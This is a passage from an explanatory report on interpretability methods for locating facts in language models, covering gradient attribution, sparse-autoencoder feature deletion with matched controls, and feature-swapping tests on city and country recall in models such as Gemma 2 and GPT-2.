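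The omitted-variable term arises because other things change along with the feature. Suppose two quantities are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, even though changing the first alone doesn't affect the output. The same problem occurs between tokens. The probe in this study reads only the final token, so it predicts no effect from deleting a feature that fires only at "Tower", no matter how much recall depends on that feature.

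The last term, the edit-gradient covariance, matters for deletion because deleting a feature is a large edit on prompts where it is strong and no edit where it is off, and the model's sensitivity may vary across the same prompts. For example, if a feature x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is x²/4, the slope is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The attribution is then the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. Multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average slope (0.5) gives −0.5, and the covariance is the remaining −0.5.

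In this example, though, the true average effect of deletion is −0.5, because the output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and stays the same on the others. The gradient estimate is twice the true effect because it extends the slope at 2 all the way to 0. Attribution is only a first-order estimate, so researchers have to compare it with real interventions.

### Predictions against real interventions

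Guo and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included country capitals, country languages, birthplaces and occupations, as well as antonyms and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to test them. In the main analyses they compared only prompts with the same answer and the same number of tokens, because a probe fitted to a whole task mostly picks up differences between answers and prompt lengths.

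For very small steering steps, the attribution had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs and was always closer to the measured effect than the probe weight was. The typical probe weight was 130 to 400 times too large. Attribution was almost guaranteed to succeed here, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change, and these steps changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

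In a harder test, Guo and colleagues deleted features by setting them to zero one at a time, at every token except the first, and left the reconstruction error in place. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 percent.

The second range looks worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as a miss, and the probe predicts zero whenever a feature is off at the final token. A probe that reads an average over all tokens mostly avoids this problem, but its predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16 to 54 percent of features. Reading at the final token therefore explains only part of the original probe's failure.

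Gradients predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. The evidence on geography is limited because the tasks on capitals and languages each had at most three groups of comparable prompts, compared with 71 for the task of identifying the right person in a sentence with two names.

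Guo and colleagues tested which score picks the most influential features. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten features by each score and deleted them together on new prompts. In all 28, the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weight. They also had a larger average effect than those chosen by class-mean difference in 24 combinations, and than those chosen by FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlated features, in 23. The overall advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results. They also chose the attribution sets to maximise the predicted effect of deletion, and the test measured the actual effect of deletion.

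A feature can have a large effect on the answer without being specific to one fact. For example, a feature that promotes city names in general could have a high attribution for "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Using the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" as the output score would largely cancel such a feature's effect. Attribution can also be high for a feature that only identifies the tower, if later layers depend on that information to produce the city.

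### Deleting the first and the twenty-third feature

An example from Guo and colleagues shows how far the rankings can differ. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected and ranked 39 features for the country-language task. Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient estimates were close to both results, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.352 and 0.41.

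Deleting the 23rd feature made "Turkish" more likely, so the feature had been lowering the answer's probability, perhaps by promoting other continuations. It therefore affects the answer but is not an obvious candidate for where the model stores the fact. Its effect was much smaller on two other prompts. Deleting it raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and that of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy. None of these deletions changed the model's top answer.

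Guo and colleagues call the example post hoc because they wrote the rule for choosing it after the main analyses. The rule required the attribution set to have a larger effect than the FDFI set, and only this combination of model and task qualified. The example therefore illustrates the difference between the scores but is not evidence that attribution is better.

### A test where the true features are known

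Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) avoided this problem by training a tiny model on synthetic data with 32 known features. The model had to compress them into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. A match counted as a recovery if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, where 1 means the directions lie along the same line.

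In the better SAE, all 22 true features had a match with similarity above 0.90. But two of the matched SAE features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, stayed at zero on all 500 samples containing the true feature, so deleting them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, this happened for three of 18 recovered features.

These figures come from a rerun of the experiment under stricter computing conditions. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77 percent of the features that scored above 0.90, but the results don't support that description. In the original run, 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE (77 percent) never fired, but only one of those 17 scored above 0.90.

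All five inert matches in the repeat occurred because the tiny model had stored pairs of true features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for each line. Since an SAE feature can only have a positive activation, it fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. A comparison that kept the sign would have rejected these matches. However, a feature that is inert when deleted can still be effective for steering. Steering negatively along one of these features' decoder directions raised the output for the true feature it never fired for about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

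Bal also tried a small version on GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight matching and eight non-matching prompts each. Bal used the difference between the two average vectors as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had an SAE feature with a similarity of at least 0.5. One of those seven features never fired on its concept, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. A bigger problem for this kind of ranking is that one SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Checking that a candidate fires on the entity's name takes almost no compute and would catch the matches that never fire.

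### Where gradient estimates fail

Large edits are the most common problem. Guo and colleagues steered with steps of different sizes and checked how often attribution's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response per unit. It was in all 28 combinations of model and task when the step was one standard deviation, in 16 when the step equalled the feature's maximum activation, and in only five when the step was five times that maximum. About three would be expected by chance.

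Deleting several features together can also be too large an edit for gradients to estimate accurately. On the Italy prompt, the gradient estimates were that deleting either set of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both deletions made it less likely. The estimates for the single features on the same prompt were close to the real effects.

Saturation makes gradient estimates miss real effects. *AtP* (2024) explains that this happens in attention, where a softmax function turns scores into weights between 0 and 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Tower" and one other token, and the score for "Tower" is 8 points higher. Its weight is then 0.9997, and the slope is almost zero. If deleting a feature lowered that score by 10 points, the weight would fall to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. A feature that helps later heads find the entity's name could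 therefore rank near the bottom even though recall depends on it. *AtP* corrects this by calculating the change in attention weight exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

The curvature that matters most is usually later in the network. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component they were changing, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They add a second-order term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. In the earlier example with output x²/4, this term changes the prediction at x = 2 from −2 to the correct value, −1.

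Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests that the gradient estimate is reliable, while a score near 1 or above means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score for the saturated attention weight is about 5, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but the corrected prediction is still a fall of only 0.02. Splitting the edit into smaller steps and correcting each one helps in such cases. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang leave for future work the extra curvature that an SAE's encoder can introduce.

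That extra curvature matters when the outcome is the activation of features in a later SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected. A gradient estimate that keeps the original selection misses every feature that enters or leaves it. Updating the selection cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair of SAEs, but it made predictions of the model's own output worse. This problem doesn't arise when the outcome is the probability of "Paris", because no later SAE is involved.

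A shortlist for a landmark fact should therefore include the features with the highest attribution, features with a poor reliability score, and a few that fire strongly on the landmark's name despite a low attribution, in case saturation has hidden their effect. As with labels, the features should be tested on different prompts from those used to choose them.

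## Deleting a feature and measuring what the model can no longer recall

A researcher can measure a feature's effect on the model's answer, which a gradient only estimates, by deleting the feature while the model processes a prompt, letting the remaining layers run, and comparing the result with the original answer. The deletion is a single subtraction, but how to interpret the result depends on what the researcher leaves in place, which tokens they edit, and what else they measure.

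### Subtracting one contribution

Deleting feature j removes its contribution from the residual-stream vector x:

x' = x − a_j d_j

Here a_j is the feature's activation and d_j is its decoder direction. Everything else is unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues get the same result by setting the feature to zero in the reconstruction, then adding back the original error. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also defines ablation as subtracting exactly the feature's contribution at every token.

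Subtracting a feature's activation times its decoder direction d_j can leave part of the vector along d_j, because decoder directions overlap and other active features may contribute along it, as may the SAE's reconstruction error. The feature may even remain active when the edited vector is encoded again. If the activation is 12 and the encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of 0.8, subtracting 12 d_j lowers the feature's pre-activation by only 9.6, and a ReLU SAE would still give the feature an activation of 2.4. Subtracting the vector's whole projection onto d_j would remove everything along that direction, but it would also remove parts of other features.

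### The damage an SAE does by itself

Some researchers instead replace x with the edited reconstruction. The model then receives

x̂ − a_j d_j = x − a_j d_j − error

Comparing this edited model with the original measures the combined effect of losing the feature and losing the SAE's reconstruction error, and the error can be much larger than the feature. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, so the error could account for up to 35 percent. If 200 features were active at a token, the average feature would account for about a third of a percent.

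Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this problem in their main analysis by running the model once with the reconstruction x̂ and once with x̂ − a_j d_j, so the two runs differ only in the feature. But the reconstruction damages the model in both runs. If the reconstruction alone has cut the probability of "Paris" from 60 to 5 percent, deleting the feature can lower that probability by at most 5 more percentage points.

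Leaving the reconstruction error in place keeps the model closer to its normal state, but the error may also contain information about Paris, which would hide the effect of the deletion. Running the test both with and without the error can help, because an effect that appears only without it suggests that the error contains some of the same information.

### Zero or the average

Setting an SAE feature to zero is a natural way to delete it, because most features are off at nearly every token. If a feature fires on 0.01 percent of tokens, with an average activation of 10 when it does, its average over all tokens is 0.001. Replacing its value with that average is practically the same as setting it to zero.

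The choice matters when the average comes from a selected set of prompts. Mean ablation gives the feature its average value m_j:

x' = x − (a_j − m_j) d_j

Suppose a feature for landmarks has an activation of 12 on the Eiffel Tower and averages 9 on fifty landmark names. Zero ablation subtracts all 12 units, including any signal to later layers that the text mentions a landmark, so it tests whether the model needs the feature at all. Mean ablation subtracts only 3, leaving the feature at its landmark average, so it tests whether the model needs what is particular to the Eiffel Tower.

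Mean ablation, which sets a feature to its average activation, adds the feature to tokens where it was off unless the researcher edits only the tokens where it fires. The average can also be a value that never occurs. If the feature's activation is 18 on half the names and zero on the rest, the average is 9, and the later layers receive an input unlike either case.

### Which tokens to edit

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the obvious place to delete an Eiffel Tower feature is at "Tower", since the feature is probably inactive at "of". Deleting it at every token also covers any unexpected places where it fires, but doesn't show which token mattered.

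The effect of deleting a feature at "Tower" depends on the SAE's layer. If attention has already copied information from the name to later tokens, the deletion doesn't remove that copy. If the SAE's layer comes after the attention heads that read from the name, the deletion cannot affect the answer, whatever the feature represents. When a prompt mentions the tower twice, the researcher has to edit both mentions.

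It is best not to delete features at the first token, because many attention heads attend to it by default. Deleting a feature there could disrupt the whole model and look like a loss of knowledge.

### What to measure besides the answer

A claim that the model has lost one fact needs at least four measurements:

- the target fact, in several wordings
- other facts about the same entity, such as the year the tower opened
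- the same relation for other entities, with other Paris landmarks counted separately from landmarks elsewhere
- unrelated text, to detect general damage.

Random web text is a weak test of general damage when the feature is rare. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, deleting it will barely change the model's average loss, even if the deletion ruins predictions wherever the feature fires. The unrelated text should therefore include passages that activate the feature but don't call for the fact, such as a tourist's description of queuing for the lift.

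A further check tests whether the deletion affects recall of the Eiffel Tower's location or the model's use of the word "Paris" more broadly. If a passage says that Marie lives in Paris and then asks where she lives, the model can copy the answer from the text. If the deletion also makes "Paris" less likely here, it has probably removed something that promotes the word in general.

The relative drop in an answer's probability doesn't show whether the model's top answer changed. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 90 to 36 percent or from 2 to 0.8 percent, the relative drop is 0.6, but "Paris" may still be the top answer in the first case and was never the top answer in the second. It is more informative to report the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of a rival such as "Rome", and whether the top answer changed.

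### Controls that fire as often and as strongly

A fair control is a feature that fires about as often on the same tokens as the tested feature and whose contribution a_j d_j has a similar length. A feature picked at random from the SAE will usually be off, so deleting it will change nothing.

Hoang and colleagues used controls of this kind in a separate experiment on Gemma 2 2B, with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, applied to the residual stream after layer 12. They studied four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label assigned to certain trigger words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word after a few examples. For each task, they selected features that were active at the final token in at least 90 percent of examples and consistently active across prompt types, which gave sets of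 4 to 78 features. They deleted each set at the final token, this time keeping the reconstruction error, then repeated the deletion with 20 control sets of the same size and similar activation frequency and strength.

The model had answered every test example correctly before the deletion. Deleting nine selected features of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the label task to 18.4 percent, while the control deletions left it at 93.6 percent on average. Deleting the selected features reduced accuracy more than the average control deletion in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The smallest loss was 4.3 percentage points, on copying with the ReLU SAE, compared with 1.7 points for the controls.

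Deleting the control features also lowered scores, by between 1.3 and 7.9 points on average. Without the controls, a researcher might have attributed that loss to the selected features too. The controls may also be imperfectly matched to the selected features. If Hoang and colleagues measured frequency on the task's own prompts, every feature that met their thresholds was already in the selected set, so the controls must have been somewhat less consistent. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points, but it could matter for smaller gaps.

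These results concern operations on the prompt, not stored facts. Hoang and colleagues also studied features related to which country a city is in, but they didn't report matched-control deletions for those features. Their design would be easy to apply to landmarks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher deletes two features at the last token of each landmark's name, one labelled "Eiffel Tower" and one labelled "landmarks in Paris". They also delete 20 matched controls for each feature. The table gives invented figures for the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

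| What the prompt asks for | Eiffel Tower feature deleted | Paris landmarks feature deleted | Average control deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Eiffel Tower | −1.60 | −1.20 | −0.10 |
| Its opening year and the metal it is made of | −1.45 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Cities of other Paris landmarks | −0.02 | −0.95 | −0.08 |
| Cities of landmarks elsewhere | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| "Paris" copied from the passage | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

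If the probability of "Paris" was originally 60 percent, deleting the Eiffel Tower feature reduces it to about 12 percent, since e^(−1.6) is about 0.20. Deleting the Paris feature reduces it to about 18 percent, and deleting an average control reduces it to about 54 percent. Based on this row alone, the Eiffel Tower feature looks like the better candidate for holding the tower's location.

The other rows, however, show that deleting the Eiffel Tower feature impairs the model's recall of the opening year and the metal almost as much as its recall of the city, so the feature probably helps identify the tower. Deleting the Paris feature impairs recall of the city for the Eiffel Tower and other Paris landmarks, but it hardly affects recall of anything else about the tower and has little effect on copying "Paris" from the passage. We would expect this pattern if the Paris feature carries location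 and the model uses it in recall.

Twenty controls support only a modest statistical claim, because a tested feature no different from its controls would still have the largest effect of the 21 about 5 percent of the time. Lowering that chance to 1 percent would require 99 controls.

### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

Templeton and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known early experiment in deleting SAE features during recall, using Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Answering requires three facts: Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento.

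"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested a model on a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. It set each active feature in a middle-layer SAE to zero, one feature and one token at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest effects were labeled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". All except "Capitals" correspond to the person in the prompt or to intermediate steps toward the answer.

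Looking only at the most active features would have missed most of these features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. On this prompt and one about a character's emotions, the effect of deleting a feature correlated only 0.12 with its activation but about 0.81 with its gradient-based attribution.

A second prompt about Bryant asked for his team's biggest rival, and the expected answer began with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, so they mattered when the question required the state, not whenever the prompt mentioned Bryant. This comparison is much better evidence than the Sacramento result alone.

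Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they chose other rival answers, the method also found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, it found mainly features for the words of the prompt or the coming answer, perhaps because the relevant steps took place before or after the middle layer. The experiment had no matched controls and didn't test other players. It is good evidence that this model used intermediate facts on this prompt, but the California feature's effect doesn't show where the weights store the link between the Lakers and California.

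### A large test on facts in Gemma 2

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, ran a much larger test. They used ParaRel, a collection of statements with a missing answer, such as "Heaton Park is located in", which covers dozens of relations in several wordings each. For each statement, they selected the features whose activation exceeded 30 percent of the highest activation in any layer and set them to zero. They measured the result as

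relative drop = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

where the probability is that of the correct answer. They did the same for SAE features at three places in the model and for MLP neurons that an established method had linked to each fact.

| What they deleted | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Features of the MLP's activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
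| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Random directions in the MLP's activations | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the smaller model, features of the residual stream after the MLP had about 1.9 times the effect of neurons. Deleting only the most active of these features caused a drop of about 0.6, roughly three times the drop from deleting a single neuron. Chen and colleagues conclude that features influence the expression of knowledge more than neurons do and are therefore better units for studying it.

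The appendix gives a reason to doubt the size of this advantage. The "before" probability comes from the original model, but the "after" probability comes from a model that receives the edited reconstruction without the error. The drop therefore includes damage from the reconstruction itself, which doesn't affect the neuron results because neurons need no reconstruction. Chen and colleagues don't describe a baseline with the unedited reconstruction. One of their graphs starts at zero deleted units, but they don't say whether the model received a reconstruction at that point.

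The choice of baseline could change the measured effect a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60 percent in the original model, 30 percent after reconstruction alone, and 9 percent after the selected features are also deleted. The relative drop is 0.85 from the original model but 0.70 from the reconstruction. If deleting only the most active feature leaves 24 percent, the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, so most of the drop from the original model would come from the SAE's reconstruction error, not from deleting the feature.

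The damage from reconstruction may have been smaller. The figures for the residual stream after attention also include this damage and are only 0.42 and 0.55, so reconstruction doesn't always destroy recall. But SAEs at different places in a model can differ in accuracy and in how much they affect later layers. It is also unclear which SAEs produced the results. The main text refers to Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, while Chen and colleagues' appendix describes training an SAE with different settings and using the transposed encoder as the decoder. If an SAE was trained with a separate decoder, replacing that decoder with the transposed encoder could make its reconstructions much worse.

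The comparison with random directions is inconclusive. Chen and colleagues describe these directions as an orthonormal basis. If that basis is complete, it reconstructs a vector exactly, so this control would include none of the damage caused by the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. They didn't test random SAE features of similar frequency and strength. Their method selects the most active features in the model, which could include features tied to grammar, formatting or the first token. They don't state which tokens they edited, so first-token features are hard to rule out.

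The deletion test also measured only the correct answer to each statement. For evidence that features are specific, Chen and colleagues instead found that features associated with five relations became more active as statements from those relations made up more of the input. This suggests that the features distinguish kinds of fact, but a feature for statements about official languages could show the same pattern without distinguishing French from Russian. They did test FeatureEdit, their separate method for editing weights, on unrelated questions.

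The results are therefore best read as upper estimates of how much the selected features contribute to factual answers. They don't establish that features hold facts better than neurons, and they provide little evidence about any particular middle-layer SAE because the features were selected from all layers. Repeating the deletions with the error left in place and with matched SAE features as controls would resolve most of these objections.

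### When deleting a feature changes nothing

Later layers compute their outputs from the edited vector, so they may partly compensate for the deletion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting an Eiffel Tower feature makes the attention heads that read from "Tower" contribute 2.0 less to the preference for "Paris" over "Rome". If other heads and MLPs now contribute 1.7 more, the preference falls by only 0.3, which understates how much the feature contributed on the original prompt.

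A model can compensate for a deletion without any mechanism that detects damage. An MLP that normally reduces a strong signal for "Paris" will reduce it less when the signal is weaker. An attention head's weights add up to one, so if it attends less to "Tower" it must attend more to other tokens, and one of those may also point to Paris. Normalisation rescales each layer's input to a standard length, so if a deletion shortens the vector by 5 percent, everything that remains becomes about 5 percent larger. The alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found could also supply the answer by a longer route.

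A researcher can look for compensation by recording what each head and MLP adds at the final token before and after the deletion. If the final rescaling is held fixed, the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is the sum of these contributions and that of the final token's initial vector. If the contributions from heads that read from the name fall while others rise, the deletion had an effect that can't be seen in the total. If all the contributions change only slightly, there is no sign of compensation.

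Other features in the same layer may also carry the information. Templeton and colleagues suspect that changing a single feature within its normal range seldom has an interesting effect because related features are usually active with it. If deleting the Eiffel Tower, Paris and France features separately lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.1 each, but deleting them together lowers it by 2.5, then in each single deletion the other two features made up for the loss of the third. Deleting three features also does more general damage than deleting one, so the joint deletion needs to be compared with deleting three control features together.

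Averaging across prompts can also hide effects. Hoang and colleagues deleted features they had selected for a task about which country a city is in, and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 features had enough data for this analysis, but only 25 changed the scores in one consistent direction when deleted. About 80 percent had a diffuse pattern or no identifiable one. A deletion might therefore raise the score of "France" on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving an average change near zero. Reporting the result for each prompt avoids mistaking this for no effect.

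Even a consistent effect can barely change the probability. If "Paris" leads its only serious rival by 9 logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) and deleting a feature cuts that lead to 6, the probability of "Paris" falls only from 99.99 to 99.75 percent. The lead shrinks by a third, but a test that counts correct answers would show no change.

A null result is more informative if the test could have detected an effect. Researchers can check this by replacing the entire vector at "Tower" with the average vector for landmark names. If "Paris" stays just as likely, the model doesn't depend on that vector at that layer, so deleting any one of its features is unlikely to change the prediction. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, but deleting the feature makes no measurable difference across many prompts, the model can evidently do without the feature there, though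 it may still use the feature when it is present.

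## Swapping features between countries and cities

If deleting a feature makes "Paris" less likely, the feature may have specified Paris, or it may have supplied something the model needs for any question about a place. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an interchange intervention. They replace the values of chosen features with those features' values on another input, then check whether the model's answer changes to the answer for that input.

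### One swap, step by step

Suppose a researcher has picked out some features that seem to carry the country a city is in. The prompt whose answer should change is the base, here "Paris is a city in the country of". The prompt that supplies the new values is the source, here "Tokyo is a large city". The swap then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the source and record the chosen features' activations at "Tokyo".
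2. Run the model on the base as far as the SAE's layer and encode the vector at "Paris".
3. Give the chosen features the values from "Tokyo" and leave every other feature alone.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the residual stream at "Paris", and let the remaining layers run.
5. Check whether the model answers "Japan".

If F is the set of chosen features, the edited vector is

x' = x_base + Σ_(j in F) (a_j,source − a_j,base) d_j

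This version keeps the base prompt's reconstruction error. Suppose F contains a France feature, with activation 11 at "Paris" and 0 at "Tokyo", and a Japan feature, with activation 0 at "Paris" and 9 at "Tokyo". The swap deletes the France feature by subtracting 11 times its decoder direction, and replaces it by adding 9 times the Japan feature's decoder direction.

The researcher then repeats the swap with a base prompt about a different attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". If the features encode only the country, the model should still answer "Europe".

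### Why a swap tests more than a deletion

Deleting a feature can only show that the right answer becomes less likely, which general damage to the model can also cause. Swapping features tests for a specific wrong answer. Damage is very unlikely to make the model say that Paris is in Egypt when the new features come from Cairo, in Peru when they come from Lima, and in Japan when they come from a Japanese city. Swapping a feature that only tracks familiarity would also fail to produce these answers, because its value is about the same for all famous cities.

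Swapping also gives the features values they actually take, whereas zero or a very high value may never occur at that token. The resulting vector can still be unnatural, because no ordinary text produces one with the country features from Tokyo and everything else from Paris.

But a feature that identifies the city would also pass this part of the test. If the swap makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo, it will answer "Japan" when asked for the country, but also "Asia" for the continent and "Japanese" for the language. Only the questions whose answers should stay the same can show that the feature identifies the city.

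Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned both requirements into a benchmark. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For a set of features that supposedly carries one attribute, they calculate

Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute matches the source

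Iso = share of swaps after which another attribute still matches the base, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A value of 50 on the last score means that the features have not separated any attributes. If the base and source have no attributes in common, swapping nothing gives an Iso of 100 and a Cause of 0, and a perfect swap of the whole city gives the reverse, so both score 50.

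### Whole countries in Gemma 2 2B

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace one country with another in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the capital, currency and language of ten countries: China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

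They worked with groups of features from SAEs at every layer. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token and layer, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped any feature that fires on more than 1 percent of tokens in general text. Each set of features that remained linked counted as one group.

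A prompt produced about 70 groups. When Deng and colleagues deleted the groups one at a time, two or three typically had a much larger effect on the output than the rest. Most of these had labels that fitted the country or the relation in the prompt. But none of the high-impact groups from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, so a search of the labels for Spain would have missed all of them.

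On the question about China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. Deleting China's group changed the top answers to "Madrid" at 39 percent and "Warsaw" at 10 percent. The deletion apparently removed information about which country was meant, but not about the need to name a capital.

The more demanding test was to delete China's group and amplify Nigeria's, using questions worded differently from the prompts that had produced the groups. After this change, when asked about China, the model gave "Abuja" as the capital with a probability of 87 percent, "Naira" as the currency with 75 percent and "English" as the language with 71 percent.

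Each country served as the target for 27 questions about the other nine. The model gave the target country's answer in 96 percent of cases. The rate was 78 percent each for Poland and Spain and 100 percent for the other eight, so Spain's group usually produced Spain's answer despite its labels.

Swapping relations worked nearly as well. Deleting the group for capitals and amplifying the one for currencies made the model answer a question about China's capital with "Yuan". Across 60 such tests, the answer matched the new relation in 92 percent of cases. Changing the country and the relation together worked in 90 percent of cases, but the success rate ranged from 100 percent for capitals to only 2 of 18 attempts for the Russian currency. A repeat on Gemma 2 9B gave 93 percent for countries, 97 percent for relations and 92 percent for both together, and the Russian currency was again correct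 in only 2 of 18 attempts.

Deng and colleagues amplified the target group at a strength they had tuned for success, whereas a strict interchange intervention would have copied the group's values from a second prompt. The rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. They also come from only ten countries, although the change of wording makes it less likely that the groups depended on one template.

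Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, where the model has done little more than process the country's name. Deng and colleagues defined each country's group as the features that appeared in its groups for all three relations. For China, this rule keeps features common to questions about its capital, currency and language, and discards any that are specific to one of them. The rule is therefore poor at finding a feature that holds the fact that China's capital is Beijing, although it is good at finding features that identify China.

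The groups for relations appeared only from layer 14 onwards, and the model depended on some more than others. Deleting the capital group on the question about China cut "Beijing" from 97 to 6.4 percent. Deleting the currency group left "Yuan" as the top answer, at 59 percent instead of 80.

### Country against continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger, whose standard for saying that features contain a fact is described at the start of this report, tested whether swapping SAE features can change which country a model places a city in without changing the continent. Their 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2 small and four early SAEs, but it shows the test clearly.

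GPT-2 small recalls few facts about geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the cities for which the model then produced the correct country and continent. They also dropped names longer than one token, which left 40 cities. Pairing every city with every city gave 1,600 swaps for country and 1,600 for continent. They used 70 percent of these swaps to choose features and 20 percent for the final test.

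To choose features, they learned a mask, which is a number m between 0 and 1 for each feature:

new value = (1 − m) · base value + m · source value

Training adjusted these numbers to produce the required answers and gradually pushed them to 0 or 1, so by the end each feature was either swapped or left alone.

They ran the same procedure on two other kinds of unit. The first was what they call the model's neurons, which are the 768 entries of the residual-stream vector. The second came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the vector into new coordinates and adjusts the rotation until swapping some of those coordinates gives the required answers. DAS is supervised with the correct answers for this task and an SAE is not, so DAS serves as an estimate of how well the best possible linear features could do.

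The table gives the results at layer 1 for swaps that should change the country and preserve the continent.

| Units swapped | Country changed correctly (%) | Continent preserved (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
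| Supervised directions (DAS) | 94 | 93 | 94 |

The score is the average of the two accuracies. For neurons, it is (96 + 46) / 2 = 71. At layer 5, neurons scored 73, the OpenAI SAE 70 and the supervised directions 94. So the best SAE did about as well as using no SAE, and the other three SAEs did worse.

Some of the low scores partly reflect damage from reconstruction, but this can't explain much of the OpenAI result at layer 1. With that SAE's reconstruction in place and no swap, the model still answered 95 percent of the questions correctly.

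### How much a score of 71 means

The average does not show how lopsided the neuron result is. To change the country, the mask swapped 89 percent of the vector's entries, which is close to replacing the whole city. For the opposite task, changing the continent while preserving the country, it swapped only 12 percent, which is close to doing nothing. The scores were almost the same, at 71 and 72.

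When two cities are on the same continent, the continent will be correct whether or not it is swapped. If 24 of the 40 cities were in Europe, 10 in North America and 6 in Asia, 44.5 percent of the pairs would share a continent. Swapping the entire vector could then change the country correctly every time and preserve the continent in 44.5 percent of cases, for an average score of about 72. Swapping nothing would earn the same score on the opposite task, changing the continent while preserving the country.

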